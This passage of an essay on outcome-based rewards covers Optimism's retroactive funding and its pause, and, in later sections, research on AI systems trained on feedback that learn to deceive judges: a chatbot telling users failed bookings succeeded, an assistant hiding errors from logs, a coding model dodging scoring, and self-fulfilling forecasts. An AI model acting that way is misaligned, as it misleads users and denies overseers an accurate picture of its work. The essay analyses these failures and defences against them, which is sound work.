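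Now suppose the developer trains the agent on 5,000 uses of the shortcut. The chance that none of them causes a blackout is:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So there is a 61% chance that the shortcut appears to save $1,000 every time, and training will then make the agent use it more. Even an enormous penalty for blackouts has no effect if none occur. There is also a 30% chance of exactly one blackout, in which case the shortcut appears to lose $3,000 per use, three times the true loss.

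The developer would need about 30,000 uses of the shortcut to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one blackout. On a real grid, the developer would have to wait for the disaster that the training was supposed to prevent. A simulator could run the shortcut 30,000 times without cutting off anyone's power, but it would produce the blackouts only if its designers had included whatever causes them.

Markets have the same difficulty. Careless investors usually lose their money in the end, but one participant in the discussion of the 2022 post pointed out that this offers little protection against catastrophes no investor has experienced. Until such a catastrophe happens, investors who ignore the risk will earn more than those who turn down dangerous projects.

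The safe record of prizes is weak evidence for a similar reason. If one prize in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, 300 prizes would still have a 74% chance of causing none.

An engineer who understood the grid might reject the shortcut before anyone used it, because she could work out that it would sometimes overload a line. This is a strong reason to judge the plan as well as the result. But her past forecasts can't show whether she estimates such small risks well. After 5,000 uses without a blackout, a forecaster who put the risk at one in 10,000 and another who put it at one in a million would have almost identical Brier scores.

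## What waiting costs, and whether the promise to pay is kept

Even ordinary outcomes can take years to appear, and somebody has to bear the cost of waiting for them. For a person who hopes to be paid later, the usual way to measure that cost is the present-value formula:

Value today = p × R ÷ (1 + i)ᵀ

R is the reward, T the number of years until it arrives, and p the chance that it arrives at all. The required return, i, is what the person could earn on the money elsewhere, or the interest they would pay to borrow it. A programmer who needs 10% a year and has a 60% chance of $100,000 in five years should value that prospect at:

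0.6 × $100,000 ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $37,300

The doubt takes off $40,000 and the wait takes off almost another $23,000.

The same prospect is worth more to people who already have money:

| Who is waiting | Required return | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| A team with savings in the bank | 4% | $49,300 |
| A typical investor | 10% | $37,300 |
| A programmer living on a credit card | 25% | $19,700 |

If the work costs $30,000, it is worth doing for a team with savings but not for a programmer who would have to borrow on a credit card, even if both would write equally good software. A pool that pays only after the fact therefore favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

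The programmer could sell part of the reward in advance, as with an impact certificate. An investor who needs a 10% annual return would want about 80% of the reward for $30,000. One who needs 15% would turn her down, because even the whole reward would be worth slightly less than $30,000 to him.

Investors can spread only some of the risk. The 60% might combine a 75% chance that the software succeeds with an 80% chance that the funder still pays for successes in five years. Someone who backs 20 projects can expect about 15 to succeed, but if the funder closes the pool, all 15 lose their reward.

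More frequent payments would help the programmer. If the funder paid the $100,000 in 60 monthly instalments, each with the same 60% chance of arriving, the promise would be worth about $47,500 today. The programmer would also find out much sooner if the funder had stopped paying. But the funder would have to start judging the work after a month, and would lose most of the hindsight it was waiting for.

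In the discussion under *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, one participant asks whether funders should pay in stages and take money back when projects fail, or whether that would only add administration. One of the agenda's writers suggests measuring how many days builders go without funding and how many leave when it ends. This would at least show which schemes people can live on, without having to settle how much good the work did.

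### Optimism's promise

Optimism offers the best test of whether builders can count on a retroactive funder, because it set aside a fifth of its tokens, about 859 million OP, for rewards. That should have made p, the probability of payment, high. But many recipients in the second round were surprised to be rewarded, which suggested to Optimism that few had worked in the hope of a reward.

Surprise is only rough evidence, since some recipients may have expected a payment but not such a large one. Builders also had only one earlier round on which to base their expectations. A few people were already thinking about future rewards. When Optimism nominated contributors to an Ethereum upgrade, one developer asked whether they should now choose work that Optimism was likely to favour. Another worried that the payments would draw people to visible, popular tasks.

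Builders later had more reason to expect money. In a November 2024 talk, *Optimism Retro Funding*, Cervone (2024) described another 800 million OP as planned for future rounds. In July 2025, Optimism's Budget Board estimated that the reserve could support its first proposal of 87 million OP a year for about eight years. The board counted the size of the reserve as a reason to spend more. One participant replied that having the tokens didn't mean Optimism needed to spend them.

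The board soon cut its proposal to 5 million OP for Season 8. In January 2026, the Optimism Foundation, which manages much of the network's money, paused the programme for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the reserve. No new reward tokens were forecast to enter circulation between May 2026 and April 2027.

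The Foundation explained the pause in Optimism's *Season 9* (2026), saying it wanted to concentrate on its own software and on winning large companies as customers. It had found that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did not make the network more decentralised where that mattered. Optimism's *Proposal to Align the OP Token with Superchain Success* adds that the pause would slow the release of new tokens. Optimism was about to spend half of its revenue buying OP back, and handing out more of it would have worked against that.

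Some critics of the programme welcomed the pause. GFX Labs complained in 2025 that Optimism had spent years chasing projects that exploited the rewards without showing how they had helped the network. In response to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026), GFX Labs generally agreed with stopping but objected that the Foundation's shifting goals had undermined a separate grants programme.

Gonzalez (2026), in *Governance Review #81*, called Optimism's wider changes a pragmatic attempt at efficiency but warned that they left less room for experiments and community participation. Optimism Fractal, a small community group, mentioned the pause when explaining why it was moving its efforts elsewhere. It also had other reasons, including that only one person had come to its last event.

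### What became of the reserve

In January 2026, the Optimism Foundation wrote in one post that it "may" propose another use for the remaining tokens, and in another that it would do so during Season 9, which ended in June. In August, Optimism still listed 777.6 million OP as preserved for future retroactive rewards, so it had neither paid out the reserve nor formally withdrawn it.

But the reserve had lost most of its value. Unchained's *Optimism's $3 Billion Retroactive Funding Round Draws Criticism for Name Change* valued 850 million OP at more than $3 billion before the fourth round in 2024. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* implies a price of about nine cents per token in 2026, which would make the 777.6 million OP worth about $71 million.

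Builders waiting for a fixed number of tokens bore this risk as well. According to Gonzalez, one ETH bought about 4,580 OP when Optimism set its council budgets in mid-2025, and about 11,000 by the end of Season 8. A reward of 45,800 OP would have fallen in value from 10 ETH to about 4.2 ETH. The leaders of Optimism's councils asked for 3.1 million extra OP to make up for the same loss in their own budgets.

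The vote that The Defiant describes concerned a different reserve, 546.9 million OP intended for airdrops (free tokens for users). Token holders approved its transfer to a Foundation-controlled fund for business partnerships. A development team that says Optimism's community funds it fully cast the deciding votes. In Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, the Foundation acknowledged that the sharpest criticism concerned accountability. It promised yearly totals but kept the terms of individual deals private, arguing that publishing them would weaken its negotiating position.

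The reserve for builders was not part of that vote, but a future vote could redirect it too. The people who used to vote on rewards may have no say in that decision, because Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause of the Citizens' House, which had approved the reward budgets. The update also announced plans to ask voters to put the Foundation in charge of the treasury. One person replied by accusing Optimism of killing the most innovative organisation of its kind.

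Optimism's accounts of when the rewards stopped don't quite match. In its August 2026 update, Optimism said it had started no new rounds or programmes after Season 7, which ended in July 2025. But its *S8 Retro Funding Missions* (2025) describes two programmes of monthly payments, one for programming tools and one for applications. Voters let both go ahead that July. In September, *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025) reported that 182 builders had received rewards as Season 8 began.

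The update probably treats the Season 8 payments as the end of the old programmes. Both Season 8 programmes continued from Season 7, and the Foundation had dropped a third programme that it described as new. Optimism had committed 76.4 million OP by June 2025 and 81.4 million by August 2026, an increase that exactly matches the combined budget for Season 8. The totals don't prove that builders received the full 5 million, because about 5.1 million of the committed OP had still not entered circulation.

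Optimism had never guaranteed any builder a particular sum, and most of the tokens were still there. But someone who started work in 2025 because 800 million OP was planned for future rounds had no upcoming round by early 2026. People who would have done the work anyway missed a windfall, but those who had believed the promise lost income they were relying on.

A retroactive funder is always tempted to break its promise, because it already has the work by the time payment is due. If it does, builders will trust such promises less. If the programmer who might earn $100,000 now thinks she has a 30% chance of being paid instead of 60%, the next funder has to offer $200,000 to give her the same incentive. A funder could lock its tokens in a contract that releases them only as rewards. That would stop it from spending them on something else, but it would not have protected anyone from the fall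 in the price of OP.

### Judging a model too soon

The developers of an AI model also have to choose between a quick judgement and an informed one, although the model has no living expenses to cover while it waits. The discount factor γ plays the same part in training as 1 ÷ (1 + i) does in finance, where i is the required return per period. A required return of 10% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.99974 per day.

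Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from judging early. They compare two AI policies by the total discounted reward that a person receives under each. If the judge sees only the rewards up to step N, the difference between the policies can be wrong by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

The judge misses everything from step N + 1 onwards. In the worst case, one policy gets the highest possible reward at each of those steps and the other gets the lowest. The formula is the sum of these differences in reward, with each multiplied by one more factor of γ than the one before.

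If the judge saw nothing at all, the largest possible error would be the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. After N steps, γᴺ⁺¹ of that error remains possible. With one step per day, the limits are:

| γ per day | Possible error after 100 days | Wait until it falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36% | 298 days |
| 0.999 | 90% | about 8 years |
| 0.99974 (10% a year) | 97% | about 31 years |

For a developer who cares about the distant future, 100 days of evidence guarantees very little about which policy is better. If each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.999, one policy could lead by at most 96 by day 100, while discounted rewards after day 100 could differ by as much as 904. No lead would be large enough to prove that the policy ahead was better. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible lead is 64 and later rewards could differ by at most 36, so a lead of 40 would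 be enough.

These are worst cases. A television that can't play 3D films disappoints its owner on the first evening, and the owner is unlikely to change their mind over the next eight years. The limit matters more for advice whose early and late effects may be opposite, such as advice to leave a job and study for a degree.

Liang and colleagues also work out what a short view does to the judge's choices. They assume a judge who usually prefers the better outcome but sometimes chooses the worse one, with mistakes more likely when the two are close. The chance of preferring the first outcome is:

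1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference))

The number β measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between outcomes. With β = 0.1 and a true difference of 20, a judge who saw everything would choose the better outcome 88% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that a judge who sees 100 steps will choose it between 16% and 99.6% of the time. After 298 steps, the range narrows to between 82% and 92%.

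Simulating outcomes avoids the wait, but it depends on how good the simulator is. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the small Llama-2 model behind the chatbot instead of a model ten times its size. The average utility for customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This is encouraging, but only for outcomes as simple as whether a television has a listed feature.

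### Feedback on a model that no longer exists

The model keeps changing while developers wait for real outcomes. At its fastest, Cursor produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, a complaint that arrives after 30 days is about a model 144 versions behind the current one. The fault may be gone by then, or the new model may have a worse one that nobody has had time to notice.

Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each old reply by the new model's probability of writing it, divided by the old model's. A reply that the old model wrote 20% of the time and the new one writes 2% of the time gets a weight of 0.1. But if the old model wrote it 1% of the time and the new one writes it 50% of the time, the weight is 50, and one unusual customer could outweigh dozens of others. The method also fails for replies that the old model never wrote, because they have no outcomes to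 weight.

A long delay also lets mistakes accumulate. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to 10,000 people a day, and the first complaints take 30 days to arrive, 300,000 people will have received the advice before training can begin to correct it. FutureWorld waits only one day, which avoids most of this accumulation.

### Predicting the late outcome from early signs

The usual remedy is to find early signs that predict the late outcome, and reward those. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early results into one prediction. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using employment during the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a smaller margin of error than the nine-year records gave.

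The method needs old records that contain both the early signs and the final outcome. Imagine an AI system that advises people on online courses, where what matters is whether they have a better job two years later. In the old records, 40% of students who were still studying after a month went on to get a better job, compared with 10% of those who had stopped. Under the old advice, half of the students lasted a month. A new version of the adviser raises this to 70%:

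Old advice: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

New advice: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

The developers can therefore estimate after one month that the new version will help another six people in every hundred.

This is right only if the advice affects people's jobs entirely through the early sign, and if the old relationship still holds. The new adviser might keep more students going with daily reminders, but if those extra students learn nothing more, the true figure stays at 25%. Or the adviser might recommend cheaper courses that employers don't respect, which would harm students' job prospects without changing how many last a month. Goodhart's law also applies, because the old records come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the early sign.

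Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

Developers can reduce the danger by continuing to collect the late outcomes and correcting the prediction as they arrive. *Impatient Bandits*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Spotify, used this approach to recommend podcasts that people would return to over two months. The system starts with an uncertain estimate for each new show and updates it with every day of listening, using what it has learned from shows with complete records. It tries uncertain shows more often, in case they turn out well. In the paper's tests,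 this worked better than either rewarding early listening or waiting the full two months.

Spotify can make these corrections because two months is short and it has many shows to learn from. Optimism's monthly formula also relied on early signs, such as transactions and fees, but Optimism had few long-term records to check them against. A funder in that position could pay half of each reward based on the early signs and hold the rest for two years. Builders would have some money to live on, and the funder would learn which early signs had been misleading. Builders would still have to trust the funder to pay the second half.

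### Outcomes nobody will see in time

Some outcomes come too late for any of this to work. An engineer who designs a store for nuclear waste may be trying to prevent a leak 1,000 years from now. Nobody has records linking a store's first years to its condition after 1,000 years, so the funder can't learn which early signs predict a leak. The funder also learns little if a store hasn't leaked after ten years, because a bad one probably wouldn't have leaked by then either.

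A promise of payment would hardly help the engineer even if the wait were a tenth as long. Discounted at 10% a year, $1 million paid in 100 years is worth about $73 today, before allowing for any doubt that the funder will still exist. At 3% it is worth about $52,000, but she would still have to find a buyer for a claim that neither of them would live to collect. She has to be paid while she is working, by someone who has examined the design and thinks it will hold.

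## When the rewarded actor influences the later judgement

An engineer who is paid for a promising design has a reason to make it look better than it is. Paying for the outcome instead should remove that reason, but an actor who works for months before the judgement can use that time to influence it. The actor can push up a number that the judge relies on, persuade the judge, control which outcomes the judge sees, or change the world so that a forecast comes true.

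### An app for saying good morning

In 2025, Optimism was paying app builders by a formula that rewarded transactions and users. An app that people use every morning generates plenty of both. One such app, OnChainGM, let people post "gm", short for "good morning", on the blockchain. It earned about 25,000 OP in April on 243,000 transactions.

In the discussion under Optimism's *Retro Funding: on Memecoins and Onchain GM*, one participant compared the app's 25,000 OP reward to almost six months' pay for an expert reviewer of Optimism's grants. The programme was supposed to encourage asset transfers between networks, but the app held no deposits and did nothing for such transfers. The same participant worried that the app's makers could use their OP to become one of Optimism's 40 largest voting delegates by the end of the year. Rewards that carry votes can eventually give recipients a say in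 how the funder runs its programmes.

Others suspected that much of the activity came from scripts or from people hoping for free tokens. An employee of OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, wrote in a personal capacity that such apps had "tricked" the programme and blamed the choice of metrics. All three formulas on the ballot gave weight to user numbers, so voters who thought that metric worthless could not reject it.

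Nobody in the discussion showed how many of the transactions were fake. The app's team said people used it because they wanted to, and Optimism accepted in its opening post that a simple app might attract newcomers who later try others. A count of transactions can't separate real use from fake use, because it counts taps by newcomers and scripts equally.

In May the app's transactions rose by 45% to 353,000, but its reward fell by 40% to 15,000 OP. Its reward per thousand transactions dropped from about 103 OP to 42. The programme's organisers had cut the weight of the user metric from 0.25 to 0.175, and the mix of competing projects had also changed. If the app's whole score had come from the user metric and the other projects' scores had stayed the same, the new weight alone would have reduced the reward only to 17,500 OP.

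The team was disappointed to be "penalized for increasing our impact". Badge holders had voted for a formula with four equal weights, and the programme changed the weights after seeing the results, without a new vote. The participant who reported the May figures had already publicly pointed out that the formulas changed every month, and had argued that voters would do better to react to real results than to choose a formula from simulated ones.

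Both complaints are reasonable. A funder that never changes its formula will keep paying people who have learned to exploit it, but builders can't rely on one that changes the formula after they have done the work. One participant suggested capping an app's reward at the fees it brought in. Fake transactions would then be unprofitable, since each would cost about as much as it could earn. But the cap would also limit the reward for apps that are worth much more to Optimism than the fees their users pay.

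### Lobbying and strategic votes

Applicants can lobby voters in a way that they can't lobby a formula. In Optimism's third round, applicants sent badge holders private messages asking for support. Projects needed at least 17 votes to be paid, which made some votes far more valuable than others. If a project had 16 votes, one more, even a small one, could raise its payment from nothing to the full amount, typically 45,000 OP.

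Voters can also distort their ballots to bring the result closer to what they want. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the voting rules from the first four rounds is strategyproof, meaning that none fully prevents this.

The second round paid projects according to the average of the ballots. Suppose two voters divide a pool between two projects. One thinks the first project deserves 75% of the money, and the other thinks it deserves nothing, so it gets 37.5% if both vote honestly. If the first voter instead claims it deserves everything, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wanted.

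A median resists this kind of exaggeration, because raising a vote that is already above the median doesn't change the median. But the medians for different projects rarely add up to the whole pool, so Optimism scaled them to fit, which restored the incentive to exaggerate. In one of Briman and colleagues' examples, a voter wants to divide the money 57/24/19 among three projects, and an honest ballot leads to about 51/28/22. If the voter asks for 60/20/20 instead, the result is about 52/24/24, which is closer overall to the division they want.

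Their preferred rule, Majoritarian Phantom, avoids the scaling by adding imaginary "phantom" votes. Each project receives the median of its real and phantom votes, and the system raises the phantom votes until the payments add up to the whole pool. With more than two projects, no voter can gain by misstating their wishes. The rule also keeps the total distance between the result and the ballots as small as possible.

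The drawback is that a majority can decide where the whole pool goes. If two of three voters give their whole ballots to one project and the third voter backs another, the first project gets the entire pool, whereas a proportional rule would give the second project a third of it. Majority control could hurt specialised work that few voters understand, such as the Chinese-language technical site that most badge holders couldn't judge in the first round.

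In simulations based on ballots from the fourth round, Majoritarian Phantom was more resistant to bribery than the older rules. Briman and colleagues measured this by how many tokens voters would have to move to raise a project's payment. They also generated ballots scattered around a known correct division of the money. Majoritarian Phantom came third at recovering that division, behind the rules from the first and second rounds. Its advantages over the median rules were often not statistically significant, so the practical case for switching is modest.

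Strategyproofness does not protect against lobbying. If an applicant convinces a badge holder that a weak project deserves 10% of the pool, the badge holder will honestly vote to give it 10%. Briman and colleagues do not model influence before the vote, or the damage to a voter's reputation that might discourage self-serving ballots.

An AI model can adapt its persuasion to each judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urges.

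Even when only 2% of users were of the second kind, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else good advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

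These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues claim only that some real people might give such ratings. The flattering version of GPT‑4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had also learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings. That case supports the broader worry about such ratings, but not the finding that a model will single out vulnerable people.

### Choosing what the judge sees

An actor can also influence the judgement by hiding evidence rather than changing the judge's opinions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model when its raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the judge reads a log of the work. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the judge can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed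 installation or never tried to install it.

Some made-up values show how the judge's trust affects the training. The installation works half the time. A success is worth +6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The last two columns give the judge's average rating, depending on how likely the judge thinks it is that a silent log hides a failure:

| What the assistant does | True average value | Rating from a judge who suspects 10% | Rating from a judge who suspects 90% |
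|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

Training on the trusting judge's ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors. With these values, hiding errors increases the assistant's reward unless the judge thinks that at least two in three logs that mention no failure have left one out.

Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the actor gives up real value to show that it did good work. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when the judge's view is determined entirely by what happened, a policy that earns the best ratings while the truly best policy earns lower ones must have at least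 one of these two faults.

A training method can partly correct for this if it includes an accurate description of the judge's beliefs. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF failed, the correction led to the best behaviour in three, once by luck. But some information is missing from the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off the error messages, so it is impossible to learn from any number of ratings how much the judge would mind the assistant turning them off.

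Williams and colleagues saw a chatbot learn to exploit its judges' limited view. Simulated users asked it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed, and the users couldn't see this. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their plans instead, and those who gave up never found out that the tool was broken. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

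Both papers used small models or simplified examples, but Cursor's coding model later showed related behaviour in a real product. It sent invalid commands that kept its likely failures out of the scoring. In Kongsilp's 2026 test, the simulated customers who thanked an assistant for failed work had the same limited view as the booking chatbot's users.

### Customers who leave without buying

Hindsight simulation should prevent much of this, because the judge sees what happened before giving a rating. In arguing for it, Liang and colleagues assume that the world model's errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer. This is a fair assumption for any particular television, but the chatbot influences which television the customer buys, and therefore which outcome the world model simulates.

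In their study with real participants, only buyers learned anything about the outcome. A chatbot trained this way could avoid bad ratings by discouraging purchases. Suppose customers give a 5 when a television turns out to suit them, a 1 when it doesn't, and a 4 when they leave after a friendly conversation. For a television with a 60% chance of being suitable, the average ratings are:

Recommend it: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

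Talk the customer out of it: 4

Training would favour the second reply, even though buying this television could be worth +0.2 on average on the study's scale, which runs from −1 to +1 with no purchase at 0. With these ratings, the chatbot does better by discouraging any purchase that is less than 75% likely to succeed, although customers can benefit from any purchase above 50%.

The results are partly reassuring. The hindsight-trained chatbot achieved an average utility of +0.43 with real participants, so it can't have sent everyone away. In the main simulation the average was only +0.18. That could mean 18 customers in 100 bought exactly the right product and the other 82 left with nothing, some after the chatbot put them off a good purchase.

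Full hindsight would close most of this gap, because customers who left would also learn what they had missed. This is easy to provide in a simulation, but a real shop would have to contact people who bought nothing and tell them which of its products would have suited them.

The later judgement is harder to keep independent when the advice affects what people do for months. To predict how well a student will do in an online course, a world model has to estimate how hard she will work, and that may depend on what the adviser said. If the developers leave the conversation out of the simulation, they miss the adviser's real effect on her motivation. If they include it, the adviser might learn to use phrases that lead the world model to predict success.

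### Forecasts that change the event

A forecaster can earn a good score by making the event more predictable, without deceiving the judge. For example, if a newspaper publishes a forecast of high inflation, readers may buy goods early and so push prices up. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on events it couldn't affect, and have not tested what happens when a model in public use influences the events it forecasts.

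Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for the best-scoring forecast in such cases. Suppose the chance of high inflation is 70%, and a published forecast pulls that chance a quarter of the way towards itself. A forecaster who says 70% leaves the chance where it was and can expect a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). One who says 80% raises the chance to 72.5% and can expect:

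0.725 × 0.2² + 0.275 × 0.8² = 0.205

The exaggerated forecast gets the better score, and by Chan's formula 80% is the best forecast of all. The reason is that the expected Brier score is the sum of two parts:

(forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Usually the forecaster can change only the first, so they do best by being accurate. But if exaggerating the forecast pushes the event towards certainty, it can reduce the second part by more than it adds to the first.

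Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more worrying example. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then:

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Applying the Brier score to their formula gives these results:

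| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts are self-fulfilling, but the best score comes from announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one very likely. Even a forecaster restricted to those three would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, because the score doesn't depend on whether the bank survives.

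Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer wants. But such a rule has to reward accuracy very unevenly. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error entirely.

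They also suggest changing the training so that each step treats the effect of the model's last forecast as fixed and only adjusts the model to match it. In the bank example, a model that started at 30% would move to about 25% and eventually settle at 10%, while one that started at 75% would move to about 77% and settle at 90%. Both end up accurate without steering towards the more predictable result, but the second still settles on a forecast that makes a bank run likely.

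*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting what will happen under each possible response. In its simplified Covid example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Cases stay low with distancing and rise without it, so any unconditional forecast proves wrong. A forecaster who predicts few cases with distancing and many without it can be right about both.

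But only one of those predictions gets tested, and the forecaster may influence which one. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 5%, and a hospital picks whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 for the first treatment. If the forecaster falsely says that the first treatment cures nobody, the hospital chooses the second, and an accurate forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Nobody discovers the false claim, because no patient receives the first treatment.

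Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and offer two remedies. One ties the forecaster's reward to the decision maker's goal. If the forecaster's pay depends on how many patients recover, misleading the hospital also lowers that pay. Adding a small accuracy score can then keep the forecaster honest.

The other remedy scores only the forecaster's error and leaves out the event's unpredictability. One way to do this for a forecast p is to observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On average, (p − y₁) × (p − y₂) equals the squared error. A hospital treats enough patients to supply the two outcomes, but a country has only one inflation rate each year.

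### Which defence works against what

Rewarding the plan instead of the result removes the incentive to influence later outcomes, but still leaves the actor a reason to persuade the judge. Funders and developers who do reward outcomes have several defences:

| Defence | Inflated metric | Persuasion | Hidden outcomes | Changed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated resolver | No | Yes | If it has its own sources | No |
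| Criteria fixed in advance | No | Partly | No | No |
| Random audits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Several independent judges | Partly | Partly | If they see different evidence | No |
| Records made at the time | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A model can't persuade an isolated resolver like the one Turtel and colleagues use, but isolation doesn't help if the resolver counts the wrong thing. Optimism's formula was isolated from the "gm" app's team and still counted every tap. Isolation also doesn't stop a forecast from causing a bank run, which the resolver would then correctly record.

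Fixing the criteria in advance mainly protects the actor. It also stops a lobbyist from getting them changed later, but makes them easier to exploit. Optimism could have announced the new weights in May and applied them from June. If the app had earned May's reward at April's rate per transaction, it would have received about 36,000 OP instead of 15,000. The difference is 1.6% of the monthly budget, a fairly small amount to pay for keeping to the formula, unless many other teams had copied the app in the meantime.

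Audits work best when the penalty grows with the exaggeration. In Chan's inflation example, a moderate penalty reduces the best-scoring forecast from 80% to 75%, and one nine times as large reduces it to 71%. No finite penalty brings it down to the true chance of 70%. Chan solves this by paying the forecaster a fixed salary and letting only the audit penalty depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor needs some way to establish the true chance, and a single year of high inflation would fit either an honest forecast or an exaggerated one.

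Hidden outcomes are easier to audit. In the television example, the shop could contact a random sample of the customers who left and tell them whether the set would have suited them. Suppose these customers change their rating from 4 to 1 if it would have suited them and to 5 if it wouldn't have. The shop would have to contact about 43% of those who left before the chatbot stopped gaining from putting people off, though in a simulation everyone could be told.

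Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. If an actor has a 30% chance of fooling each of five judges independently, it has about a 16% chance of fooling a majority. If all five read the same incomplete log, they may all be fooled together, which would leave the chance at 30%. For the booking chatbot, a second judge with access to the booking system would be more useful than four more people reading the conversation. It also helps if the actor knows nothing about who will judge it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually can't adapt to individual paid raters the way it can to the users it talks to.

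A log the assistant can't edit would have shown both the failed installation and the failed booking. Funders could likewise ask voters to record their contacts with applicants, so others can see who has been lobbied.

Keeping some forecasts private can also help. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have AI systems predict situations that their forecasts can't affect. A newspaper could do this by withholding a few forecasts at random and scoring only those. In the inflation example, a forecaster who didn't know which ones it would withhold would then do best to say 70%. But each forecast would estimate what happens if nobody reads it, so readers of the published ones would still have to allow for the effect of publication.
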